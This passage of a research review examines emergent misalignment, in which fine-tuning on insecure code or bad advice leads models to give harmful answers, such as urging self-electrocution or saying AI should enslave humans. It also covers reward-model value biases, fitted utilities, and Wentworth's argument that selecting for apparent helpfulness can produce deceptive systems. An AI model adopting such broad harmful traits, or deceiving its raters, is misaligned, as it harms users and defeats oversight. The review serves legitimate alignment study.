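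Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on scale in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small networks with hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. The smallest networks all failed, and more runs succeeded as size increased. Any two runs have the same outcome if all runs fail or all succeed, but if half succeed, two runs chosen at random match only half the time. Increasing a network's size can therefore make runs disagree more before they start to agree.

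Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. They replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the data, copies of the model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one of which failed even to answer in the required format. When the share exceeded 20%, all 80 copies performed at about the level of guessing or better. The model with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently with only 10%. But all the copies of a model started from mostly the same pretrained weights, so they probably agreed more than models trained separately from scratch would have.

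Richer data and larger models made these runs more alike, but the runs were converging on a skill that the training data rewarded. As the share of questions in the data rose, a copy that couldn't answer in the right format made more errors. In the black maze, an agent that used the red channel earned as much reward as one that used the green, and more mazes of the same kind would not change that. Designers could separate the two by adding red and green lines that earn no reward. Without such data, copies of a larger network would agree more often only if the network's inductive bias favoured one channel more strongly, and experiments on arithmetic or multiple-choice questions can't show whether it would.

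## Do language models trained on narrow bad examples generalise to the same broad trait?

Fine-tuning trains an existing conversational model further on a small set of new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users electrocute themselves, suggestions of violence as a way to make money quickly, and claims that AI should enslave humans. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly harmful examples. They have since produced it by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports.

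The effect is a good test of the claim that inductive biases rank the candidates alike. Examples of bad medical advice fit at least two solutions, "give bad medical advice" and "be harmful in general". Both lead to the answers in the training data, and they come apart only when someone asks about another subject. A large language model has almost certainly formed both concepts during pretraining, so inductive bias has to settle which one it learns. Agents that could find a yellow line by its red or its green brightness faced a similar choice, and they split. Language models of several families and sizes tend to learn the broad solution. (This isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, because the training examples are themselves bad, but the data leave the choice open in the same way.)

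### Forcing a model to stay narrow

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why models learn the broad solution rather than a narrow one. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

They first tried to block the broad solution by mixing in good advice on other subjects. When a sixth of the examples were bad medical advice, the model still became broadly misaligned, even though the broad solution fit the good examples poorly. General misalignment disappeared completely only when they diluted the bad advice to a ratio of 1 to 12, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

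What worked was a penalty on changes outside medicine. Training minimised

loss on the bad medical advice + λ × (change in predictions on other subjects)

The change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of the original model and the fine-tuned one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. So the model could learn the narrow solution, but ordinary training didn't produce it.

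With a weaker penalty, the model sometimes seemed to have no general misalignment, but the misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made to its parameters. The model had learned the broad solution, but just too weakly for it to affect the answers.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and broad solutions. They trained each in three forms: a single vector added to the activity of one middle layer, a very small adapter, and a larger adapter. An adapter is a set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed.

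The researchers first compared the efficiency of the two solutions. They scaled each one up and down and measured its loss on the medical examples at each parameter norm. The norm is the overall size of the parameters, so it measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model. The broad solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually at a smaller norm.

For the second comparison they added noise. If x is the learned change and y is a random change at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

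x′ = √(1 − ε²) × x + ε × y

When x and y have the same length, x′ has that length too, so a larger ε rotates the change further in a random direction without making it bigger. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. A solution that tolerates more noise probably occupies a larger region of parameter space, which would make training more likely to find it.

Finally, they started from a narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The model returned to the broad solution, both with the single vector and with adapters. This is the most direct evidence of the three, because the model had already learned the narrow rule and, in this case at least, did not keep it.

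#### Why a condition could be expensive

The broad solution does better on medical examples, which is odd because the narrow one could give exactly the same medical answers. The researchers tentatively suggest that a narrow model needs a condition, roughly "if the question is medical", and does much worse whenever it applies that condition wrongly.

The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the training answer. This grows very quickly as p approaches zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broad model always gives the right token a probability of 0.5. A narrow model gives it 0.6 when its condition works, but in 5% of cases the condition fails, the model reverts to giving good advice, and p falls to 0.001. The losses are

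Broad: −ln 0.5 = 0.69

Narrow: 0.95 × (−ln 0.6) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.001) = 0.485 + 0.345 = 0.83

The narrow model gives the right token a higher average probability, 0.57 against 0.5, but has the higher loss. With these numbers, the broad model has the lower loss once the condition fails about 3% of the time.

However, it isn't clear why the condition would misfire at all, since language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat any doubtful case as medical. The condition may work badly while the model is still learning it, so that training reaches a good version of a rule without a condition sooner. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, and that general attitude may be easier for a model to learn than when to apply it. None of these explanations has much direct evidence yet, although the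 measurements they are meant to explain look solid.

### Looking for another way through training

The penalty changed the training objective. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a better-behaved solution without changing the objective. They fine-tuned one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on risky financial advice and varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training steps at each stage. In some schedules the steps shrank steadily, and in others they grew and shrank in cycles.

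They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest gap in score. With 24 test questions, the gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100. With the largest sets, of 200 and 320 questions, it fell to about 1.5 to 4 points, so most of the apparent advantage was noise from having too few questions. Runs that fitted the financial advice better were generally more misaligned elsewhere, whatever their schedule.

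This suggests that the path training takes matters little, but the test was narrow. All the runs used one model and one dataset, and a different step size is a fairly mild change.

Comparing different seeds comes closer to measuring the agreement rate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, and compared every model with a copy trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned than their copies with both seeds, three with only one seed, and seven with neither. The result was therefore the same with both seeds for nine of the 12 models. In the other three, the difference was in the same direction with both seeds, so the seed probably changed the strength of the effect more than its direction. All 12 models became misaligned when fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead.

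They also saved copies of each model during training, and the results complicate the idea that the broad solution is simply easier. On insecure code, models had learned 93% of the coding task, on average, before any significant misalignment appeared. The models seem to have learned a mostly narrow solution first and moved to the broad one later. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in five of the seven cases that showed it, while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Early stopping never worked with medical advice, because misalignment appeared after about 39% of training.

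But a model stopped early in training may not be as narrow as it seems. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, one large model they had stopped early did about as badly as the fully trained version. This resembles the misalignment that Soligo and colleagues uncovered by scaling up the parameters, so the shift to the broad solution may begin well before it shows up in answers to ordinary questions.

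### Is there one concept of misalignment inside the model?

If fine-tuning selects a concept that pretraining has already formed, models fine-tuned on different bad examples should end up using the same internal representation. Soligo and colleagues report evidence of this. They computed a direction for misalignment by taking a model's average internal activity during misaligned answers and subtracting its average activity during aligned ones. The directions from different fine-tunes were nearly the same, and the researchers could use the shared direction to control the misaligned behaviour. They also found that the broad solution affects a model's predictions more than the narrow one does on the kind of text seen in pretraining, which would make sense if the broad solution uses a concept that pretraining had made important.

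Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked at smaller components called attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on medical, financial and sports advice. For each copy, they transplanted 368 heads into the original model, one at a time, and ranked them by how far each pushed the model's activity in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three top fives would be less than one in a thousand.

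The heads also affected behaviour. When Haseeb and Tahir restored the original outputs of each copy's top five heads, misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% in the medical copy, from 51% to 13% in the financial one and from 42% to 11% in the sports one. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. These figures come from only nine questions, and the medical copy wrote all the sample answers used to find the directions, which may have made the copies look more alike. All three copies also started from the same weights. Still, they reused much of the same machinery despite training on different bad examples, as one would expect if it was there before fine-tuning.

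But when Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, included insecure code, the directions were no longer all similar. They point out that the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of people asking for advice. Cosine similarity is 1 for matching directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the model Olmo, it averaged 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and insecure-code directions.

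The medically trained model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%, so the two fine-tunes cannot have been using the same direction in the same way.

This means that the earlier agreement came partly from testing similar datasets, and that two models that both count as "broadly misaligned" may have learned different things. A shared concept is still possible, since a model might represent harmfulness in several ways and reach it by different routes.

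### Closeness, format and length

Li and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the whole effect, which is that fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour most on questions that resemble the training examples. They measured how far 822 questions that people had asked chatbots lay from the average training example, using the model's activity before fine-tuning. The closer a question was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because the researchers averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that gave the best result.

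They argue that this counts against the popular view that the model has acquired an evil persona, because models simply instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They used a model's activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict between about a fifth and a half of the variation in how harmless its answers would be afterwards.

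If this is right, the common outcome may not depend on a ready-made concept of evil. Capable networks largely represent the same inputs as similar, so a habit learned from one set of examples would spread to much the same questions in each network. This would be a more modest way for shared representations to produce shared generalisation, and nobody seems to have tested it across separately trained models.

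The form of the examples also matters a lot. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as conversational advice, while keeping the content the same. This lowered the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average, so about half of the effect remained. The drop would probably have been smaller if the models had generalised only from the meaning of the examples.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), answer length produced a more misleading result. The researchers fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice failed to bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the risky advice misaligned the model again. They conclude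 that the phenomenon is brittle. Their corrected experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because length explained the apparent recovery and the later resistance to risky advice, while the first misalignment appeared either way. If anything, the model's return to the same broad behaviour after training on the same data supports the idea of selection.

Fine-tuning might also just wear away a model's safety training, without selecting any trait. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this when they fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from an internet forum. Even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though the least popular ones caused more. But if forgetting safety training were the whole explanation, misaligned models should behave like the pretrained model they came from. The resemblance was weak, with an average correlation of about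 0.3 between their harmlessness scores across questions.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. For 12 harmful datasets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same questions with good answers. Those copies showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the harmful content of the answers must cause most of the increase seen in the models trained on the harmful datasets.

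### The same score for different behaviour

Many studies test for emergent misalignment with eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected for the original work because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein report that GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was 6% on a larger set of questions fixed in advance, compared with 20% on the eight. A reader's comment on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* complains that an open model in the original work reached only 4 to 5%. Later datasets gave much higher rates, so these low figures are no longer a strong reason to doubt that the effect exists. But eight questions are a poor basis for deciding whether two models have learned the same thing.

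Domingues and colleagues tested eight models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets, with 3,202 questions about eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, flattery, discrimination and dangerous advice. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after it, their measure is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.5 because it covers half the distance to the worst possible rate. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the models' scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The lowest-scoring model has an unusual design, and the adapters may have barely affected it.

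Among the 104 fine-tuned models, 1,317 pairs had identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of those pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20. Many of the pairs probably scored zero, so part of the problem is that the original questions miss some changes in behaviour. For instance, the models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on those questions, although their tendency to discriminate had risen by 0.18.

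The old questions measure the overall amount of misalignment fairly well but are much less informative about its kind, so they are a coarse test, like moving the coin in CoinRun. The comparison mixes different models and datasets, with only one seed for each combination, so it can't show how often repeated runs of the same procedure would agree.

### From a trait to a goal

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence so far that pretraining supplies the concepts and fine-tuning selects among them. A few thousand examples on one subject can change a model's answers on many others, and so few examples could hardly teach it that much from scratch. The experiments with the penalty show something that the game-playing agents could not, which is that training can move a model from one workable solution to another because of a measurable bias towards the second.

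However, the models learn a broad trait, which is not yet a goal. Under the intentional stance, a model has the goal of causing harm only if that goal predicts what it does, and the medically trained model gave misaligned answers to only about 40% of general questions. Rao and colleagues also saw no strong effect on a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, though a model with that goal should comply readily. Domingues and colleagues did find more dangerous answers in several models. The usual tests consist of single replies to short questions, so they can't show whether a model would work towards a harmful result over many steps, or find another way if the first was blocked.

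The models may also agree simply because their training data was similar. Most learned from much the same kinds of text, full of human stories in which bad advice and cruelty go together, and several studies reused the same few sets of examples, which other language models had written. Models with very different pretraining might not link bad medical advice to general malice at all. Differences between existing models suggest that the base model matters, but nobody can separate the effects of design, data and earlier safety training when all of them vary at once.

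Even a solution that most models learn can be hard to predict. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a survey of experts, conducted before the original result was published, showed that the result was highly unexpected. The experts presumably knew that language models have a concept of harm, but they had no way to tell that training on insecure code would draw on it.

The newer measurements help only partly. Norm and resistance to noise can be used to rank two solutions, but only after someone has thought of both and trained a model to adopt each one. The distance between a question and the training examples can be measured in advance, and it can indicate where misalignment will be worst, but not whether a new dataset will cause any.

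## Do different pretrained models learn the same values from the same feedback?

To test how much pretraining contributes to what a model learns later, researchers can give two *base models* identical feedback under identical settings. A base model is a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Any lasting difference in what the two models favour must then come from the models themselves or from chance. Two capable base models almost certainly both have concepts such as love and freedom. If they still rank the two differently after training, then sharing those concepts was not enough to make their rankings match.

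### What a reward model learns

People can't judge every answer that a language model writes during training, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their judgements. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that a judge chose and one that the judge rejected. In the standard method, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) describe in *RewardBench 2*, the network gives each answer a score r. Its predicted probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

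exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

and training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

If the chosen answer scores one point more than the rejected one, the network assigns 73% probability to the judge's choice and the loss is 0.31. If the chosen answer scores one point less, the loss is 1.31.

A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between its scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt would change none of the predictions, so researchers compare reward models by how they order the answers. The comparisons in the data also underspecify what the network learns, as the CoinRun levels did. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a dataset in which every rejected answer is obviously bad. A reward model could learn crude preferences about format or refusals from such a dataset without learning anything about subtle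 truthfulness.

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score instead of text, so the reward model starts with whatever the language model had already learned.

### Love and freedom

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six built from Meta's Llama models and four from Google's Gemma models. They used 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with half asking for the worst thing instead. For each version, they recorded how the reward models ranked words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. Some of the words concern *agency*, the pursuit of individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and others *communion*, or relationships with other people ("love", "friends").

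The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did as answers to positive questions, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions. This reversal matters because a model that gave high scores to words just for being common or familiar would rank them highly for both kinds of question. The evidence is weaker for the five moral themes the researchers also tested. For example, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst.

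The difference between the families was moderate, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the results followed a bell curve, a random result from the family with the higher average would exceed a random result from the other about 61% of the time. The ten highest-scoring words for the Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so even they favoured communion in their top ten.

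These ten reward models also differed in size and training data. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. But Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models themselves. They measured the probability that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, assigned to each word as an answer. Llama again leaned towards agency and Gemma towards communion, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the pretrained ones, so the difference existed before anyone collected feedback on the models' answers.

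### The same feedback for each base model

To control for everything except the pretrained model, the researchers trained their own reward models from these two small models, using the same preference pairs and settings. This time they scored every token in the models' vocabularies, and they repeated the scoring after every 1,000 training steps.

With a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start and narrowed over the first 4,000 steps. The Gemma-based model came to rank words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "families" higher and "accuracy" lower. The rankings of agency and communion words settled after about a third of the training, but a gap between the two models remained.

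More data reduced the difference, but in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, the researchers needed roughly 100,000 to mitigate it. Two other comparisons suggest that this amount is not always enough. A reward model built from Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from the Llama-based model at the largest amount of data. Another research group had trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on more than 630,000 pairs, and these still differed strikingly. That group had added a term to the training objective to preserve the models' ability to write text, which may also have preserved their original leanings.

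The two models partly converged as they received more feedback, which suggests that the feedback contained some information about how to weigh love against freedom, even though few pairs can have tested this directly. Where feedback contains no such information, there is no reason to expect more feedback to make models converge.

The experiment is good evidence that shared concepts don't guarantee a shared ranking, but it doesn't directly test goals. Most of it covers two model families and single-word answers, although earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers. A reward model also only scores text, so its biases matter for goals because developers use its scores to train a language model that does act. The researchers also fixed the random seeds, so the runs don't show how much two reward models from the *same* base model would have differed.

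### What happens when two answers earn the same reward

A language model trained against a reward model could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a given prompt x, let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, and π_base(y) the probability that the base model gives it. Training then maximises

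Σ π(y) × r(y) − (1/β) × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π_base(y))

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, and a larger β makes the penalty weaker.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This requires r(y) − (1/β) × log(π(y) / π_base(y)) to have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives the trained model, πᵣ:

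πᵣ(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y))

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the full proof. Training keeps the base model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that depends on the reward. For any two answers, the odds after training are therefore

πᵣ(y₁) / πᵣ(y₂) = π_base(y₁) / π_base(y₂) × exp(β × (r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is exp(0) = 1, so the odds after training equal the base model's odds.

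Suppose that feedback gives both "freedom" and "love" a reward of 2 and every other answer a reward of 0, and that β is 1. Training multiplies the weight of the first two answers by exp(2), or about 7.4, and then rescales everything to add up to 100%. For two invented base models, this gives:

| | "Freedom" | "Love" | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before training | 30% | 10% | 60% |
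| Model A after training | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Model B before training | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Model B after training | 10% | 76% | 14% |

Both models have learned from the feedback that love and freedom are good answers. But Model A still answers "freedom" three times as often as "love", and Model B still answers "love" eight times as often as "freedom". The difference in how often they answer "freedom" has grown from 25 to about 53 percentage points.

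A clear preference in the feedback would make the two models answer alike. If "love" earned 5 points more than "freedom", the odds in its favour would be about 49 to 1 in Model A and nearly 1,200 to 1 in Model B, so both would almost always choose "love". The base model determines the outcome only when the rewards are close, as they are for proxies that survive training. However, the formula applies to answers, so extending it to goals is an analogy. It also describes the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

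The calculation assumed that both models learn from the same rewards, but a developer may build the reward model from the same family as the language model. The formula doesn't describe how a reward model learns, so any leaning it inherits from that family is a separate effect. If Model B's reward model gave "love" an extra half point, the odds in favour of "love" would rise from 8:1 to about 13:1.

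Developers have a practical reason to choose a reward model from the same family as the model they are training. Malik and colleagues trained a model called Tulu against 17 reward models. Three built from Llama Instruct scored higher on a test of reward models than any built from Tulu. Yet Tulu averaged only 54.5 to 56.4 on nine tasks after training against those three, compared with about 60 after training against good reward models built from Tulu itself. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model, so their later training must also have left differences that matter.

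### Other traces of the base model

Malik and colleagues also checked whether reward models favour text from related models. They collected eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and had reward models from the Tulu, Llama and Qwen families rank them. Each family's reward models ranked the answers of their own base model, or of closely related ones, slightly higher than the other reward models did. This held for both preference datasets used for training. An inherited preference for a certain style could explain the result without any difference in values, but the result does show that the base model's influence extends to full-length answers.

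Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied a choice with more obvious moral content. Someone has baked a bad cake and asks how it tasted. The speaker can be honest, be kind, or say something like "not amazing". The researchers described a speaker's choice with a formula from psychology, which gives each possible reply the value

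w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Here information is how well the listener can work out the speaker's true opinion, kindness is how good the listener will feel, and impression is how well the reply conveys the image the speaker wants to project. The researchers used a model's choices to estimate the three weights and where that image falls on a scale from 0 (entirely kind) to 1 (entirely informative).

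The researchers trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size on each combination of two feedback datasets and two learning methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised following instructions and honesty made both models put more weight on information. But under every combination, the Qwen model gave more weight to information and less to impression than the Llama model did. The choice of base model seemed to matter more than the choice of feedback or method.

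In a separate experiment, instructions to be informative or to be kind shifted the choices of models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in much the same way. This is roughly what one would expect if models share the concepts of honesty and kindness but weigh them differently by default.

The differences between the base models lasted except under the learning method PPO, where the projected image ended near 0.7 for both models and both datasets. Under the other method, DPO, the Qwen model ended close to 1 and the Llama model nearer the middle. All the PPO runs used the same reward model, which may be why their results were similar. That reward model was one of the ten Llama-based ones that Christian and colleagues examined, so if developers share a reward model, their models may all pick up the leanings of its base model.

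Model families differ in design, data and much else, but even the pretraining seed can affect what a reward model learns. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that reward models diverged on data unlike their training data, and that they agreed considerably less when their base models were pretrained with different seeds. When one reward model scored an answer highest among several, others that shared its pretraining seed also tended to overrate that answer. If developers treat disagreement between models as a warning, a group of models that differ only in their final stage of training may therefore give fewer warnings than its size suggests.

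### Do preferences become more alike as models grow?

The main evidence against lasting differences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models many choices between pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted a *utility* to each outcome, a number that represents how much a model prefers it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ² to allow for inconsistent answers, and the predicted probability that a model prefers x to y is

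Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

More capable models tended to have more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data causes this. They compare it to the way networks' descriptions of the world also seem to converge with scale. If they are right, future models might share a ranking of outcomes as well as the concepts used to describe them.

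But part of the increase may come from measurement. The less capable models answered less consistently, which would make any two of them look different. If two models had identical preferences, but half of the variation in each one's measured utilities were noise, the correlation between their measurements would be only 0.5. With 10% noise, it would be 0.9. The rise in similarity could also reflect the feedback that developers use to turn language models into assistants, since much of it rewards the same kinds of answers.

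Two models can also have very similar utilities overall but disagree about which outcome is best. Suppose one model assigns freedom a utility of 3, love 2, a parking fine −2 and a plague −3, and another assigns the same values except that love gets 3 and freedom 2. Their cosine similarity, the measure Mazeika and colleagues used to compare utilities, is 25/26, or 0.96, yet they would choose differently between love and freedom. If training selects one proxy from several that earn similar reward, how the models rank the top outcomes matters much more than their agreement that a plague is bad.

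Christian and colleagues found a trend in the opposite direction. For each word, they compared its probability p in a Gemma model with its probability q in a Llama model, using the score

½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

The score is positive for words that Llama favours. The first factor keeps the score small for words that neither model would say. To check the score, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the score picked out all ten.

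In all 21 pairings of a Gemma and a Llama model, "freedom" scored higher than "love", and the gap generally grew with the size of either model. In pairings with Llama 3.2 3B, the gap was 0.89 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, 1.45 for the 9-billion-parameter model and 1.94 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

These figures come from language models answering a single question, so they are weak evidence about values in general. Larger models may also answer more decisively. If a small Gemma model says "love" somewhat more often than "freedom" and a large one says it almost every time, the score rises even though both have the same favourite. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models express more confident preferences. Greater decisiveness could therefore explain some of both trends, because it would reduce the noise that makes similar models look different and would make a real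 disagreement between two families easier to see.

Critics doubt that fitted utilities describe anything stable enough to compare. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's preference ranking of countries changed with its deployment context. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) supports part of the original work. It examined models' choices rather than their stated preferences, and again found stronger and more coherent preferences in more capable models. However, it also cites research in which different models' stated values agreed almost perfectly, but their behaviour often departed from those values.

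*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models do better work when the incentive is an outcome to which they assign higher utility. Blind judges made 8,400 comparisons between work a model had produced with a high-utility outcome as the incentive and work produced with a low-utility one. The better incentive did not reliably lead to better work, even though the paired outcomes usually differed widely in utility. Utilities that predict questionnaire answers but not effort on a task are weak evidence of goals, so large models may have different goals even if their utilities converge.

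## What does this mean for the claim that natural abstractions make alignment easier?

If networks naturally form the concepts that people use, the intended goal may be among the simplest that training can find, and an AI might learn it before anyone has solved the alignment problem. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) makes this hopeful case in detail, but gives the whole scenario only about a 10% chance of working.

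### How alignment could happen by default

A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain everything there is to know about trees, but it would be very hard to point to the part that represents trees. But in some neural networks trained for prediction, a single neuron, or one direction in the network's activity, responds to trees. Wentworth calls this a simple *embedding* of the concept. He thinks it happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction. The exact positions of the molecules inside a tree make no difference to anything far away, so a network with limited capacity does better to keep only a summary.

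He expected the same of human values. "Human" is a natural abstraction like "tree", and humans have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of humans should include what they value. He guessed there was a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

In the second step, developers train the predictive network further on feedback about what people want. This feedback never measures human values perfectly, because the people who give it make mistakes and are sometimes fooled. But the network already contains a model of human values, so it can score well just by using that model. If the feedback is too noisy for training to detect where it differs from human values, the network may never learn to pursue what the feedback actually rewards. Human values, the intended goal, would then be the proxy,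 which reverses the usual roles.

Wentworth gave this second step a 10 to 20% chance if the first succeeds. Multiplying by 70% gives 7 to 14%, which fits his overall figure. He roughly halved that figure for the long term because the aligned AI would have to help align its successors, and nobody could tell for sure whether it was itself aligned.

Chan, Lang and Jenner later critically reviewed the theory behind the first step in *Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques* (2023), and Wentworth and Lorell then proved their theorems about natural latents. Those theorems do not support the step from representing human values to pursuing them.

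### The window

The second step works only if the feedback is good enough to single out human values but too poor to reveal how the developers collected it. Wentworth warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what it depends on. Suppose raters label outcomes as good or bad. In 2% of cases something fools them in a predictable way, and random slips also flip 10% of all the labels. The network could learn to predict any of three things:

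- politeness, which differs from the raters' judgement (before slips) in 20% of cases
- human values, which differ from it in 2% of cases
- the rating process itself, which never differs from it

Suppose that politeness takes 10 bits fewer to specify than human values, and that the rating process takes 20 bits more, because it includes the raters' weaknesses. When two candidates disagree about a case, its label favours the one that matches the raters' judgement by an average of

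(0.9 − 0.1) × log₂(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.54 bits

If training selects the candidate with the best combination of simplicity and fit, human values overtake politeness after

10 / (0.18 × 2.54) ≈ 22 labels

where 0.18 is the difference between 20% and 2%. The rating process overtakes human values after

20 / (0.02 × 2.54) ≈ 394 labels

The window therefore runs from 22 to 394 labels. If slips flipped 40% of the labels instead of 10%, it would run from about 475 to 8,550. Both ends increase by the same factor, so random noise widens an existing window but can't create one.

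Human values are never the best candidate if the network already has a convenient concept of the rating process. If that concept takes only 1 bit more to specify than human values, it becomes a better candidate than human values after about 20 labels, before human values become better than politeness.

Real training doesn't weigh simplicity against fit so neatly, but the calculation suggests that too much feedback is a more likely problem than too little, since developers now train on tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. With 100,000 labels, 10% of them flipped, the calculation would favor human values over a rating process that takes 20 more bits to describe only if the raters' predictable mistakes affected fewer than about one case in 12,700.

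Wentworth expects most training objectives to miss the window. He hopes that developers might find it by trying many objectives and keeping the systems that seem to do what people want. But this selects systems for how good they look, so he expects deception to be the main failure. A system can deceive people this way without planning to, because the process can make it good at looking helpful.

### Human values or their ingredients

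Wentworth later said that his post had communicated the first step badly. He endorses the claim that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions, meaning that many systems would have concepts for the things people care about. He is agnostic about whether the values themselves are natural abstractions. He also said that his 70% had referred to the inputs, and raised it to at least 85%. The original post gave the 70% for "a simple embedding of human values", so he became more confident, but in a weaker claim.

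Freedom may be an input to almost everyone's values, yet people disagree about how much of it to give up for safety. The reward models built from Gemma and Llama could both score "love" and "freedom", but they ranked them differently. If a network has only the inputs, it has to represent human values as a long combination of concepts. At 13.3 bits per concept, as in the earlier counting example, a goal that balances 20 concepts takes about 266 bits, before specifying how much each one counts. Training would be unlikely to select such a goal over one that takes a single concept.

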